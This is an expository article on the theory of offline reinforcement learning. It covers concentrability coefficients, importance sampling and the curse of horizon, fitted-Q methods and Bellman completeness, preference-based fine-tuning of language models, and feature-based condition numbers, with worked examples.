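# Concentrability and condition-number assumptions in offline reinforcement learning

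## Learning a policy from fixed data

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how to choose actions over time to collect as much reward as possible. In offline reinforcement learning (older papers say "batch"), the learner must produce a decision rule from a fixed dataset of past interactions, without trying any actions itself. How well this can work depends on what the dataset contains, which theorists measure with concentrability coefficients and condition numbers. A concentrability coefficient compares how often a decision rule would visit each situation with how often the situation appears in the data. A condition number makes a similar comparison for directions in a space of numerical features. Most positive results about offline learning assume that a quantity of this kind is small.

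Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, compare offline learning with two other settings. A learner with a simulator can request a sample of any action in any situation. An online learner can only act and observe what follows, so it has to divide its effort between exploring and using what it has already learned. An offline learner can neither request samples nor act. Researchers accept this restriction because of the applications. Jiang and Xie (2025) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that the environment often includes patients, students or customers. Accurate simulators of people are hard to build, and an online algorithm would experiment on real people with decisions that may be bad, especially early in learning. Offline learning avoids these experiments by using logs of ordinary practice.

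### The decision problem

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R(s, a) between 0 and R_max for taking action a in state s, a distribution d₀ over starting states, and a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" refers to the transition rule: the next state depends on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. A policy π assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action in each state. Its return is the total reward it collects on average,

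J(π) = E_π[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The return never exceeds V_max = R_max/(1 − γ). Many papers instead stop the process after a fixed number of steps H, the horizon, and drop the discount. The two conventions correspond closely, with 1/(1 − γ) in the role of H, so γ = 0.99 behaves like a horizon of roughly a hundred steps. With H = 1 the problem becomes a contextual bandit: a context arrives, the learner picks one action, a reward follows, and the episode ends.

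The Q-function Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π from then on. It satisfies a consistency condition, because the value of acting now must equal the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads. The Bellman operator T^π turns this condition into a map on functions:

(T^π f)(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ f(s′, π) ], with s′ drawn from P(· | s, a),

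where f(s′, π) averages f over the actions that π takes in s′. Q^π is the only function that T^π leaves unchanged. Someone who knew R and P could start from any function at all and apply T^π again and again, and each application would multiply the largest error by γ or less. Putting a maximum over next actions in place of the average gives the operator T. Its fixed point Q⋆ belongs to the optimal policy, which takes the action with the highest Q⋆ in every state.

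Coverage concerns where a policy spends its time, and the occupancy expresses this as a probability distribution over state-action pairs:

d^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr_π[s_t = s, a_t = a].

The return J(π) equals the average reward under d^π, divided by 1 − γ. The dataset consists of n tuples (s, a, r, s′) produced by a behaviour policy π_D, and d^D denotes the distribution of their state-action pairs. Theorists usually treat the tuples as independent draws. Consecutive steps of a real trajectory depend on each other, but the simplification changes little in what follows. An algorithm computes a policy π̂ from the tuples. Its suboptimality is J(π_cp) − J(π̂), where π_cp is a comparator policy, often the optimal one. A typical theorem gives how large n must be for the suboptimality to fall below ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

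### Reweighting whole trajectories

Coverage matters even for evaluating a single fixed policy on old data, which is a simpler task than learning one. In supervised classification, the corresponding task is to count a fixed classifier's mistakes on n fresh examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed error rate is within √(log(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, that is about 1.4 percentage points for any classifier. A policy is harder to evaluate because the data contain only the outcomes of the behaviour policy's actions, and the candidate policy might have chosen different ones.

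Importance sampling corrects for the difference. It multiplies the return of each logged trajectory by the weight

∏_{t=0}^{H−1} π(a_t | s_t) / π_D(a_t | s_t),

which is the probability of the trajectory under the candidate divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. The transition probabilities cancel, so the method needs no knowledge of the environment. The average of the weighted returns is an unbiased estimate of J(π) as long as π_D gives some probability to every action that π might take. The trouble is the product. If a single-step ratio can reach C_A, the weight can reach (C_A)^H, and the error bound that Jiang and Xie derive is of order

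V_max √( (C_A)^H log(1/δ) / n ).

This is practical for H = 1, and companies use it for contextual bandits. The required n grows exponentially with H, however, unless C_A is within about 1/H of 1, which restricts the method to candidates that barely differ from π_D. An asymptotic analysis with H fixed would not reveal this problem, because the error still vanishes as n goes to infinity.

A small example from Jiang and Xie shows how much information the method discards. The process has one state and two actions. The behaviour policy picks each action with probability 1/2, and the candidate always takes the first. A logged trajectory then has a nonzero weight only if the behaviour policy chose the first action at every step, which happens with probability 1 in 2^H. At H = 20 that is one trajectory in 1,048,576, and its weight is 1,048,576. A dataset of a thousand trajectories would therefore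 give an estimate of exactly zero with probability 99.9%. Yet it would contain 20,000 rewards, about half of them for the first action, and because rewards here are a fixed function of state and action, a single reward for that action would be enough to determine the candidate's value.

The occupancies agree with common sense. The candidate puts all of its occupancy on the pair (the state, the first action), the data put half of theirs there, and the ratio is 2 at every horizon. Concentrability exploits exactly this gap between 2 and 2^H. The concentrability coefficient of a policy is

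C_π = max over (s, a) of d^π(s, a) / d^D(s, a),

and methods that estimate values state by state have error bounds that grow with √C_π where importance sampling has √((C_A)^H). Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, who require one bound on this ratio for all policies at once, credit the original definition to a 2003 paper by Rémi Munos. The saving comes from the Markov property. Exponentially many action sequences pass through the same state, so what happened there on one trajectory is informative about all the others, whereas importance sampling treats each sequence as its own branch of an ever-growing tree.

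The term "curse of horizon" for this exponential growth comes from *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018). In the paper's example, the states form a circle. The behaviour policy moves clockwise with probability ρ, and the candidate moves counterclockwise with probability ρ. By symmetry, both visit every state equally often in the long run, so the correct weight for a step is the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for that step's action. At ρ = 0.9 this ratio never exceeds 9, while the weight for a trajectory of H steps can reach 9^H. In general, the ratio of state visits can't be found by symmetry, so Liu and colleagues estimate it from the data.

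The curse of horizon does not always occur, even when weights multiply along a trajectory. Per-decision importance sampling, a common refinement, weights each reward only by the ratios up to its own step. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) gives conditions under which the variance of this estimator, and of estimators based on state visits, grows only polynomially with the horizon. Per-decision importance sampling does not avoid the curse in the one-state problem without discounting, because the reward at step 20 still needs a weight of 2^20.

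### Learning values by regression

In the one-state problem, the learner can average the rewards for each action separately. In a large state space, most states appear in the data once or never, so the learner has to generalise. It fixes a class F of candidate functions, such as linear functions of some features or neural networks of a given shape, and searches F for the Q-function. Realizability is the assumption that F contains the true Q-function. In supervised learning, the matching assumption is that the class contains the best predictor of the labels. This is enough because the labels are in the dataset, so least squares will come close to that predictor given enough data.

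No dataset contains labels for Q^π, so the standard method manufactures them. Fitted-Q evaluation starts from an arbitrary f₀ in F and, in round k, fits f_k by least squares to the targets r + γ f_{k−1}(s′, π). Each round is an ordinary regression, but its correct answer is T^π f_{k−1}, which moves with the previous estimate and may lie outside F even when Q^π lies inside. Bellman completeness rules this out by assuming that T^π f belongs to F for every f in F. Every regression in the sequence then has its correct answer within reach. (For learning the optimal policy directly, the assumption uses T in place of T^π.)

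Without completeness, errors can grow from one round to the next. John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy showed in 1996 that fitted-Q evaluation can diverge even with infinite data, exact minimisation and a one-dimensional linear class that contains Q^π. Suppose there are two states, each with a single action that leads to state 2, and every reward is zero. Let F contain the functions with value θ in state 1 and 2θ in state 2, for every number θ. F then contains the true value function, which is zero in both states. Starting from a nonzero θ, the regression target is 2γθ in both states. No nonzero function in F is equal in the two states, so F cannot match this target. If the two states appear equally often in the data, the least-squares fit multiplies θ by 1.2γ. At γ = 0.95 the estimate grows by 14% per round and is nearly fourteen times its starting value after twenty rounds. This happens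 despite good coverage, since each state makes up half the data and no density ratio can exceed 2.

Completeness is awkward to assume because, as Chen and Jiang stress, adding functions to F can destroy it. In supervised learning, by contrast, enlarging the class may require more data but cannot make the best available function worse. In the two-state problem, a class containing only the zero function is complete because T^π maps zero to zero, but adding the remaining functions θ, 2θ breaks completeness. A practitioner who suspects that the network is too small therefore cannot count on a larger one to satisfy the assumption any better.

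### Preferences between responses

Coverage also matters when developers fine-tune language models on human judgements. A person reads a prompt x with two responses, y and y′, and marks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model (1952) assumes that each response has a reward r(x, y) and that the person prefers y with probability σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A reward gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Developers fit a reward model to the comparisons by maximum likelihood. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, for which annotators ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, and every pair within a ranking served as a comparison. Only differences in reward affect the likelihood, so adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt doesn't change it. *Greedy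 Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) covers Bradley-Terry and also a general model that specifies the preference probabilities directly, without rewards.

The next step is to train the language model for high reward while holding it near the reference policy π_ref, the model from which fine-tuning starts. The usual objective is

E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL( π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) ),

where the KL divergence is the average, over responses from π, of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)). As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point and a smaller one leaves more freedom to pursue reward. The InstructGPT developers included the penalty to limit over-optimisation, in which the model finds responses that the reward model scores too highly. The objective has an exact solution, which *Human Alignment of Large Language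 Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) states: the best policy is proportional to π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β). Direct preference optimisation builds its loss on this formula.

Most of this theory treats a whole response as one action. For example, *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses a contextual bandit in which the prompt is the context and the full token sequence is the action. This suits single-turn chat, where the response does not determine the next prompt. If the responses in the data come from π_ref, coverage reduces to the ratio π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x). The horizon still matters because this ratio, like an importance weight, is a product with one factor per token, and 200 factors of 1.05 multiply to about 17,000. The Markov property does not help if the state is the text so far, since two different openings never lead to the same state. Ren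 and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, instead keep the steps separate. They study preferences between complete trajectories of a multi-step process and measure coverage by state-action ratios.

### Proofs and experiments

The evidence on how much coverage offline learning needs consists of sufficiency proofs, impossibility proofs and experiments. A sufficiency proof bounds an algorithm's suboptimality on every problem that meets a list of assumptions. The bound is for the worst case, so the algorithm may do far better on a particular problem, and the proof does not establish whether a particular dataset meets the assumptions. An impossibility proof constructs problems that meet the assumptions and shows that every algorithm, including those not yet invented, fails on at least one of them without a certain amount of data.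 This is a much stronger result than the divergence of fitted-Q evaluation, which is the failure of one algorithm. It still concerns the worst case, and a further assumption may exclude the hard problems. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) describes the field as moving between the two kinds of proof, with a counterexample leading theorists to strengthen their assumptions until some algorithm works, and then to weaken them until a new counterexample turns up.

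Ren and Xie prove upper and lower bounds on the number of trajectories needed when each trajectory has only a single overall score. If the aim is to maximise the sum of the hidden per-step rewards, about H⁴C/ε² trajectories suffice, where C is the concentrability coefficient of the comparator policy. No algorithm can improve on the order H⁴/ε², even when C is at most 2. If a trajectory counts as a success only when every step succeeds, any algorithm may need on the order of 2^H trajectories even though the concentrability coefficient stays constant, so good coverage is not enough for this objective.

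Experiments show how particular algorithms perform on particular datasets, including datasets that violate the assumptions of every theorem, but they are less suited to testing the theorems. The concentrability coefficient for the optimal policy depends on which states and actions that policy would visit. These are unknown, so, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes, nobody can compute the coefficient exactly from the data. Experimenters can use a small artificial environment whose transition rule they know, or compare results on datasets built to differ in coverage. With real logs, they must rely on proxies such as estimated density ratios and effective sample sizes. If a proxy correlates only weakly with performance, either the proxy or the theory may be at fault.

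## Guarantees when the data cover every policy

Regression keeps a learned Q-function accurate on average over the data, but the accuracy of a policy's estimated value depends on the function's error at the states and actions that policy visits. The concentrability coefficient limits how much larger the average error can be there than on the data. Bounding the value error for one fixed policy then takes only a few steps. Choosing among policies is harder, and the earliest guarantees for it assume data that cover every policy.

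### The bound for one policy

Suppose an algorithm has produced a function f as its estimate of Q^π. The matching estimate of the return is J_f(π), the average of f(s₀, π) over starting states. Its accuracy depends on the Bellman error f − T^π f, which measures how far f is from satisfying the consistency condition at each state-action pair. To see why, follow π and add up the discounted Bellman errors along the way:

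Σ_t γ^t E_π[ f(s_t, a_t) − r_t − γ f(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) ].

The last term at each step cancels the first term at the next step. Only the value of f at the start and the rewards remain, so the sum equals J_f(π) − J(π). Written with the occupancy, this becomes

J_f(π) − J(π) = (1/(1 − γ)) E_{d^π}[ f − T^π f ].

This is an exact equality and holds for any f, however poor. The difficulty is that the average runs over d^π, while the dataset contains draws from d^D. An average is never larger in size than the root mean square, and squared errors are easy to move from one distribution to another:

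E_{d^π}[ (f − T^π f)² ] = E_{d^D}[ (d^π/d^D) (f − T^π f)² ] ≤ C_π E_{d^D}[ (f − T^π f)² ].

The estimated return is therefore wrong by at most √C_π/(1 − γ) times the root-mean-square Bellman error on the data.

The remaining task is to find a function in F for which that error is small. The obvious method, minimising the average of (f(s, a) − r − γf(s′, π))² over the tuples, goes wrong when transitions are random, because the average then includes the variance of γf(s′, π), which depends on f. For example, suppose a state leads with equal probability to a state with reward 1 or a state with reward 0, after which the process ends. Suppose also that γ = 0.9, the three states appear equally often in the data, and F contains every function. Even with unlimited data, the method gives the last two states values of 0.86 and 0.14 instead of 1 and 0, because moving the values closer together lowers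 the variance. In 1995, Leemon Baird proposed fixing this by drawing two independent next states from each state-action pair, which requires a simulator.

Antos, Szepesvári and Munos (2007), in *Learning near-optimal policies with Bellman-residual minimization based fitted policy iteration*, found a remedy for fixed data. For each f, they fit a second function g to the same targets r + γf(s′, π) and subtract the squared loss of g from that of f. If F is Bellman complete and g ranges over F, the best g is T^π f. Its loss consists of the variance alone, so the subtraction leaves the squared Bellman error of f. With probability at least 1 − δ, the function f̂ that minimises this difference has a root-mean-square Bellman error on the data of order V_max √(log(|F|/δ)/n), where |F| is the number of functions in the class. (For infinite classes, a covering number takes the place of |F|.) Combining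 the steps gives the basic bound, as Jiang and Xie derive it:

|J_f̂(π) − J(π)| ≲ (V_max/(1 − γ)) √( C_π log(|F|/δ) / n ),

where ≲ leaves out a constant factor. The number of states does not appear.

Solving for n shows what coverage costs in data. An error of at most ε takes about

n ≈ C_π V_max² log(|F|/δ) / ((1 − γ)² ε²)

tuples, so a hundredfold larger C_π needs a hundredfold more data. If the dataset can't grow, the error bound becomes ten times larger instead. For a sense of scale, take a class of 24 million functions, δ = 0.05, γ = 0.9 and a target error of 5% of V_max. Leaving out the constant, the formula gives 1.6 million tuples at C_π = 2 and 160 million at C_π = 200. The size of the class matters much less, because it enters through a logarithm: squaring the number of functions roughly doubles the requirement.

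Fitted-Q evaluation has a similar guarantee under completeness. Running it for K rounds amounts to learning the value functions of a K-step problem, one for each number of steps left. The proof therefore requires the data to cover the policy's state-action distribution at each time step, which is slightly stronger than covering the discounted mixture d^π.

C_π can also exaggerate the problem because it is a maximum, so a single rare pair can determine it. If the policy spends 1% of its time on a pair that makes up 0.01% of the data, and matches the data closely everywhere else, then C_π is 100. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the ratio gives a bound that replaces C_π with E_{d^D}[(d^π/d^D)²], which never exceeds C_π and is only about 2 here. When values are linear in known features, the coefficient can be much smaller still, even where some density ratios are infinite.

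### Why choosing a policy takes more

To find a good policy, one could evaluate every policy in a class Π this way and keep the one with the highest estimate. This selection tends to favor overestimated policies, so a guarantee has to limit the error for every candidate. Jiang and Xie's bound for this procedure replaces log(|F|/δ) with log(|F||Π|/δ) and C_π with the largest C_π in Π. The first change has little effect, since a million candidates add about 14 to the logarithm. The second is the all-policy coverage assumption, and it can make the bound much larger.

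Evaluating every policy in turn is also impractical for large classes. Fitted Q-iteration, which Damien Ernst and colleagues introduced in 2005, avoids this by estimating Q⋆ directly. It works like fitted-Q evaluation, but the regression targets are

r + γ max_{a′} f_{k−1}(s′, a′),

and after the last round it returns the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest fitted value in each state. Deep Q-networks follow the same scheme with a neural network as F.

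The greedy policy brings its own coverage problem. Write π_f for the policy that is greedy with respect to f. Because π_f picks the actions that f rates highest, J_f(π_f) is at least J_f(π⋆), where π⋆ is the optimal policy. Hence

J(π⋆) − J(π_f) ≤ [ J(π⋆) − J_f(π⋆) ] + [ J_f(π_f) − J(π_f) ].

The first bracket is the amount by which f underestimates the optimal policy, and the second is the amount by which f overestimates the greedy one. Applying the telescoping equality to each gives

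J(π⋆) − J(π_f) ≤ (1/(1 − γ)) ( E_{d^{π⋆}}[ Tf − f ] + E_{d^{π_f}}[ f − Tf ] ).

Small errors on the data make the right-hand side small if the data cover both π⋆ and π_f. Requiring the data to cover π⋆ is reasonable, since a learner can hardly find the optimal policy without information about it. But π_f is the algorithm's output and depends on the random dataset, so nobody knows before learning which states and actions it will visit.

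A one-step problem shows how a small average error can produce a bad policy. Action a has reward 0.5 and action b has reward 0, and b makes up 0.01% of the data. In a dataset of 10,000 tuples, b appears about once, so a single noisy reward could lead the learner to estimate its value at 1. If the estimate for a is exact, the root-mean-square error on the data is only 0.01. But the greedy policy always takes b, and its concentrability coefficient is 10,000. The bound is tight here, since √10,000 times 0.01 is 1, the size of the overestimate. The learner chooses the wrong action even though the optimal policy, which always takes a, has a coefficient of almost exactly 1.

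The classical proofs rule this out by assuming that the data cover every policy the algorithm might return, which for fitted Q-iteration includes every π_f with f in F. This assumption does not depend on the random data, but it requires the dataset to contain many examples of bad decisions.

### How the coefficient developed

The first of these density ratios concerned only the optimal policy. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learner that can interact with the environment and restart it in states drawn from a chosen distribution μ. The restarts were meant to make exploration easier. In their example, the states form a chain, and two of the three actions lead away from the goal. With a chain length of 50, a learner that acts at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps on average to get from one end to the other. Starting some episodes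 closer to the goal removes this difficulty.

Their algorithm, conservative policy iteration, mixes a small amount of an improved policy into the current one at each round. It stops when changing actions in the states that the current policy visits from μ would gain little on average. If that possible gain is below ε, then

J(π⋆) − J(π) ≤ (ε/(1 − γ)²) · max_s d^{π⋆}(s)/μ(s),

with returns rescaled to lie between 0 and R_max. The maximum is their mismatch coefficient. It leaves out the learned policy because the learner keeps collecting new data with whatever policy it currently has, so it finds out about its own mistakes. A fixed dataset offers no such correction. The remaining difficulty is to choose μ. Kakade and Langford suggest using prior knowledge of where an optimal policy tends to go. Munos and Szepesvári (2008), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, object that finding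 a suitable distribution might be as hard as finding a good policy.

The all-policy coefficients come from a separate line of work on value iteration. Older analyses there controlled the largest error over all states. If the error of each round stays below ε everywhere, the loss of the final policy is eventually at most 2γε/(1 − γ)², and no coverage assumption is needed. Regression does not provide such control, because it makes errors small on average and may leave large ones in rarely sampled states. In 2003 Rémi Munos replaced the largest error with the average norm

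‖g‖_{p,μ} = ( E_μ |g|^p )^{1/p},

and a further paper of his in 2007 treats approximate value iteration in the same way. Moving this norm between two distributions with a density ratio of at most C costs a factor C^{1/p}. That explains why Kakade and Langford, who work with plain averages (p = 1), pay the full ratio, while bounds for least squares (p = 2) pay its square root. As p grows, the factor approaches 1 and the average norm approaches the largest error, which recovers the older results.

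Munos's condition from 2003 does not involve a policy. It requires P(s′ | s, a) ≤ C_μ μ(s′) for every state, action and next state, so no action can make a next state more than C_μ times as likely as it is under μ. Noisy environments satisfy this easily. In an example from Munos and Szepesvári, the owner of a machine decides at each step whether to keep or replace it. The state is the accumulated wear, between 0 and 10, and it increases by random amounts whose probability density never exceeds 0.5. A uniform μ has density 0.1, so C_μ = 5. In a deterministic environment, by contrast, C_μ is N when there are N states and μ is uniform, and it is infinite when the state space is continuous and μ has a density.

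Munos and Szepesvári weakened the condition to cover some deterministic systems as well. They start from a distribution ρ over states and ask how concentrated the state can become after m steps, if the policy may change at every step:

c(m) = max over π₁, …, π_m and s of (ρP^{π₁}P^{π₂}⋯P^{π_m})(s) / μ(s).

Here ρP^{π₁}⋯P^{π_m} is the distribution of the state after following π₁ for one step, then π₂, and so on. Their coefficient is a weighted average of these numbers,

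C_{ρ,μ} = (1 − γ)² Σ_{m≥1} m γ^{m−1} c(m).

The weights add up to 1, so C_{ρ,μ} never exceeds C_μ, and it can be finite even when c(m) grows without limit. For example, if c(m) = m, then C_{ρ,μ} = (1 + γ)/(1 − γ), which is 199 at γ = 0.99. If c(m) grows exponentially, C_{ρ,μ} is finite at that discount factor only if the growth is no more than about 1% per step.

The changing policies in c(m) come from the algorithm. Each round of value iteration produces a new function with its own greedy policy, and an error made in an early round passes through the greedy policies of all the later ones. The main theorem bounds the loss of the final policy by

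(2γ/(1 − γ)²) · C_{ρ,μ}^{1/p} · (inherent Bellman error) + ε,

where the inherent Bellman error measures how far F is from Bellman completeness and enough samples make ε as small as desired. Poor coverage therefore amplifies the shortcomings of the function class as well as the sampling noise, and more data do not reduce that part. At γ = 0.99 the first factor is 19,800. With rewards up to 1, a coefficient of 4 and an inherent Bellman error of only 0.001, the guarantee allows a loss of about 40 when the highest possible return is 100.

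A problem with a small coefficient can still require many samples. Munos and Szepesvári cite a 1989 result by Chow and Tsitsiklis that approximating the optimal values to within ε can take on the order of (1/ε)^k samples in smooth environments with k-dimensional states and bounded transition densities. In these environments, C_μ is bounded for uniform μ. The coefficient describes only how much errors can grow from one distribution to another, and the learner still has to approximate the value function.

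The theorem also assumes a simulator, which supplies transitions from states drawn from μ. Antos and colleagues adapted the analysis to offline data, using a single trajectory of a fixed behaviour policy. The distribution of the trajectory's states replaces μ, so the same coefficient now describes how well the data cover the environment. The proof requires the behaviour policy to give every action at least some minimum probability in every state, and the trajectory's dependence on its past to decay exponentially fast. The error above a limit set by the function class then falls in proportion to N^(−1/4), where N is the number of steps in the trajectory, so halving it takes sixteen times as much data, compared with four times under the bound above.

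Two later papers examined the constants in these guarantees. *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration* (Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári, 2010) replaced the largest density ratio with an average of its square. It also showed that the effect of errors from early rounds fades exponentially, so accuracy matters most in the last rounds. *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (Scherrer, 2014) compared several algorithms by their constants. Conservative policy iteration can have an arbitrarily better guarantee than ordinary approximate policy iteration, but it may need exponentially more rounds. A variant whose policy changes from one time step to the next achieves a similar guarantee in about as many rounds as the ordinary method.

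Chen and Jiang simplified the definition in 2019. They require one constant C to bound the ratio of the state-action distribution at any time step, under any policy, to the data distribution. This removes the series and its weights. It also puts states and actions into a single ratio, whereas the earlier coefficients compare only states and handle actions separately. The simplified definition is less general, because a single constant can't bound a c(m) that keeps growing.

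| Source | Coefficient | Policies involved |
|---|---|---|
| Kakade and Langford | max_s d^{π⋆}(s) / μ(s) | The optimal policy |
| Munos (2003) | max P(s′ ∣ s, a) / μ(s′) | None; every action in every state |
| Munos and Szepesvári | (1 − γ)² Σ_m m γ^{m−1} c(m) | Every sequence of policies |
| Chen and Jiang | max Pr_π[s_t = s, a_t = a] / d^D(s, a) | Every policy, including those that change over time |
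| Jiang and Xie | max_{π∈Π} max_{s,a} d^π(s, a) / d^D(s, a) | Every policy in Π |

The last row weakens the condition further by using the discounted occupancy of a stationary policy. This condition is sufficient for methods that search for a single self-consistent function, such as the method with the subtracted loss. Fitted Q-iteration needs the stronger condition in the row above because its errors pass through a sequence of different policies.

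### When such data can exist

All-policy coverage restricts the environment as well as the dataset. In some environments, no dataset satisfies it with a reasonable constant. Chen and Jiang's example is a deterministic tree in which each of A actions leads to a different new state, for H steps. The last step has A^H state-action pairs, and the data divide a total probability of 1 among them, so at least one pair receives A^(−H) or less. Some policy reaches that pair with certainty, so its coefficient at that step is at least A^H. With two actions and twenty steps, this is 1,048,576, as large as the biggest importance weight in the one-state problem. Once two action sequences in a tree diverge, they never reach the same state, so comparing states instead of trajectories has no advantage.

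By contrast, the coefficient can be small when the environment's transitions have low rank, meaning that P(s′ | s, a) is an inner product φ(s, a)ᵀψ(s′) of two vectors with d entries each. After the first step, the distribution over states under any policy is then a weighted sum of the same d functions, the entries of ψ. We can therefore pick d policies whose state distributions form a "barycentric spanner", which means that every other policy's distribution is a combination of theirs with coefficients between −1 and 1. The probability of a state under any policy is then at most the sum of its probabilities under these d policies. If the data are an equal mixture of the d state distributions, with actions chosen uniformly at random, that sum is d times the state's probability in the data. The random choice of actions multiplies the bound by A, the number of actions. The coefficient is therefore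 at most dA, or 40 for rank 10 and four actions, regardless of the number of states.

This construction shows that good data exist, but finding the d policies requires knowledge of the transitions, and the logs of a hospital or a shop come from whatever policy its staff followed. Low rank does help with the completeness assumption, because the class of functions linear in φ is Bellman complete when the rewards are also linear in φ. Chen and Jiang conjectured that realizability could not replace completeness even when the data cover every policy.

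Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, gave the best achievable coefficient a name, coverability. For a process with H steps, it is

C_cov = min over μ₁, …, μ_H of max over π ∈ Π, h, s, a of d_h^π(s, a) / μ_h(s, a),

where d_h^π is the state-action distribution at step h and μ_h can be any distribution. It describes the environment and the policy class, with no reference to a dataset. They prove that it also equals

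max_h Σ_{s,a} max_{π∈Π} d_h^π(s, a),

which is easier to compute by hand. For each pair, take the highest probability with which any policy can reach it, and add these up. The best data distribution is proportional to the same probabilities. In the one-state problem each of the two actions can have probability 1, so the sum is 2, and in the tree it is A^H. The sum stays small if different policies mostly visit the same places. Xie and colleagues use video games as an example. The screen can show an enormous number of images, but a few hidden game states may determine what happens next. Coverability is then at most the number of hidden states times the number of actions. Adding background noise that the player cannot influence does not increase it.

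Xie and colleagues show that coverability also permits efficient online exploration, even if the learner does not know which distribution achieves the minimum. They analyse an existing algorithm, GOLF, which keeps every function in F that fits the data so far and acts on the one with the highest predicted return. Assuming completeness and total rewards of at most 1 per episode, its average suboptimality over T episodes is of order H√(C_cov log|F| / T), up to logarithmic factors. This has the same form as the offline bound, with episodes in place of tuples. Low coverability limits how often a new policy can reach state-action pairs that earlier policies rarely visited. Liu, Viano and Cevher (2023), in *What can online reinforcement learning with function approximation benefit from general coverage conditions?*, extend the analysis to averages of powers of the density ratio. The result does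 not extend to distributions that cover only the optimal policy. The optimal policy's own occupancy is such a distribution, so one exists in every environment, and assuming that it exists cannot make exploration easier.

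## Condition numbers when values are linear in features

Density ratios are computed separately for each state-action pair, so data on one pair never improve the coverage of another. A function class can let data on one pair inform estimates for others. Suppose that the effect of a drug changes linearly with the dose. Half of the n patients in a dataset received 0 mg, the other half received 10 mg, and a proposed policy gives everyone 5 mg. Nobody in the data received 5 mg, so the policy's concentrability coefficient is infinite. But a straight line fitted to the data predicts the effect of 5 mg as precisely as n trials of that dose would. Extrapolation requires more data, and the dataset would need 10n patients to match n trials of 20 mg.

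In general, a linear class describes each state-action pair by a feature vector φ(s, a) with d entries (here the number 1 and the dose) and contains the functions φ(s, a)ᵀθ for all weight vectors θ. The data then need to cover only the directions in feature space that matter for the policy. Jiang and Xie derive the main measures of this coverage by tightening individual steps of the basic bound.

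### Replacing C_π in the bound

The proof of the basic bound uses C_π only to compare the average squared Bellman error under the policy with the average on the data. If the linear class is Bellman complete, f and T^π f are both linear in φ, so their difference is φᵀu for some vector u. The two averages are then

E_{d^D}[(φᵀu)²] = uᵀΣ_D u and E_{d^π}[(φᵀu)²] = uᵀΣ_π u,

where Σ_D = E_{d^D}[φφᵀ] and Σ_π = E_{d^π}[φφᵀ] are the feature covariance matrices of the data and the policy, without subtraction of the mean. Any number C with uᵀΣ_π u ≤ C uᵀΣ_D u for every u can therefore take the place of C_π. The argument depends on completeness. With realizability alone, the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the horizon even when Σ_D has a good minimum eigenvalue.

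The minimum-eigenvalue condition gives the crudest value of C. The smallest eigenvalue λ_min(Σ_D) is the minimum of uᵀΣ_D u over unit vectors u, so it is positive only if every feature direction appears in the data. If no feature vector is longer than 1, uᵀΣ_π u is at most 1 for every unit vector u, so C = 1/λ_min(Σ_D) satisfies the inequality for every policy. However, this C can be large merely because the data barely cover a direction that the policy of interest never uses.

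The relative condition number is the smallest C that works for every u:

max over u of uᵀΣ_π u / uᵀΣ_D u.

This is also the largest eigenvalue of Σ_D^{−1/2} Σ_π Σ_D^{−1/2}. It can be finite even if Σ_D has a zero eigenvalue, provided that the policy's features lie in the span of the data's features. It never exceeds C_π, because d^π ≤ C_π d^D at every state-action pair implies uᵀΣ_π u ≤ C_π uᵀΣ_D u.

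Mean-feature coverage comes from an earlier step of the proof. The telescoping equality contains the plain average of the Bellman error under d^π, which is E_π[φ]ᵀu, and the proof replaced this average with a root mean square. If we keep the plain average, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

(E_π[φ]ᵀu)² ≤ (E_π[φ]ᵀ Σ_D⁻¹ E_π[φ]) · uᵀΣ_D u.

The first factor on the right is mean-feature coverage. Positive and negative errors at different pairs can now cancel, so the data need to cover only one direction, that of the policy's average feature vector. Mean-feature coverage never exceeds the relative condition number, because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares.

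The number of features takes over the role of log|F|, because the logarithm of the covering number of a linear class is roughly d. Up to logarithmic factors, the basic bound becomes

|J_f̂(π) − J(π)| ≲ (V_max/(1 − γ)) √( C (d + log(1/δ)) / n ),

where C can be any of the three measures.

### An example with two features

Suppose that 90% of the data have features (1, 0) and 10% have features (0, 1). The policy visits a pair with features (0.6, 0.8) and a pair with features (0.6, −0.8) equally often. All four vectors have length 1. The policy's pairs never appear in the data, so C_π is infinite. The covariance matrices are

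Σ_D = diag(0.9, 0.1) and Σ_π = diag(0.6², 0.8²) = diag(0.36, 0.64).

Σ_π is diagonal because the two pairs contribute 0.48 and −0.48 to the other entries. The smallest eigenvalue of Σ_D is 0.1, and its inverse is 10. The relative condition number is the largest value of

(0.36u₁² + 0.64u₂²) / (0.9u₁² + 0.1u₂²).

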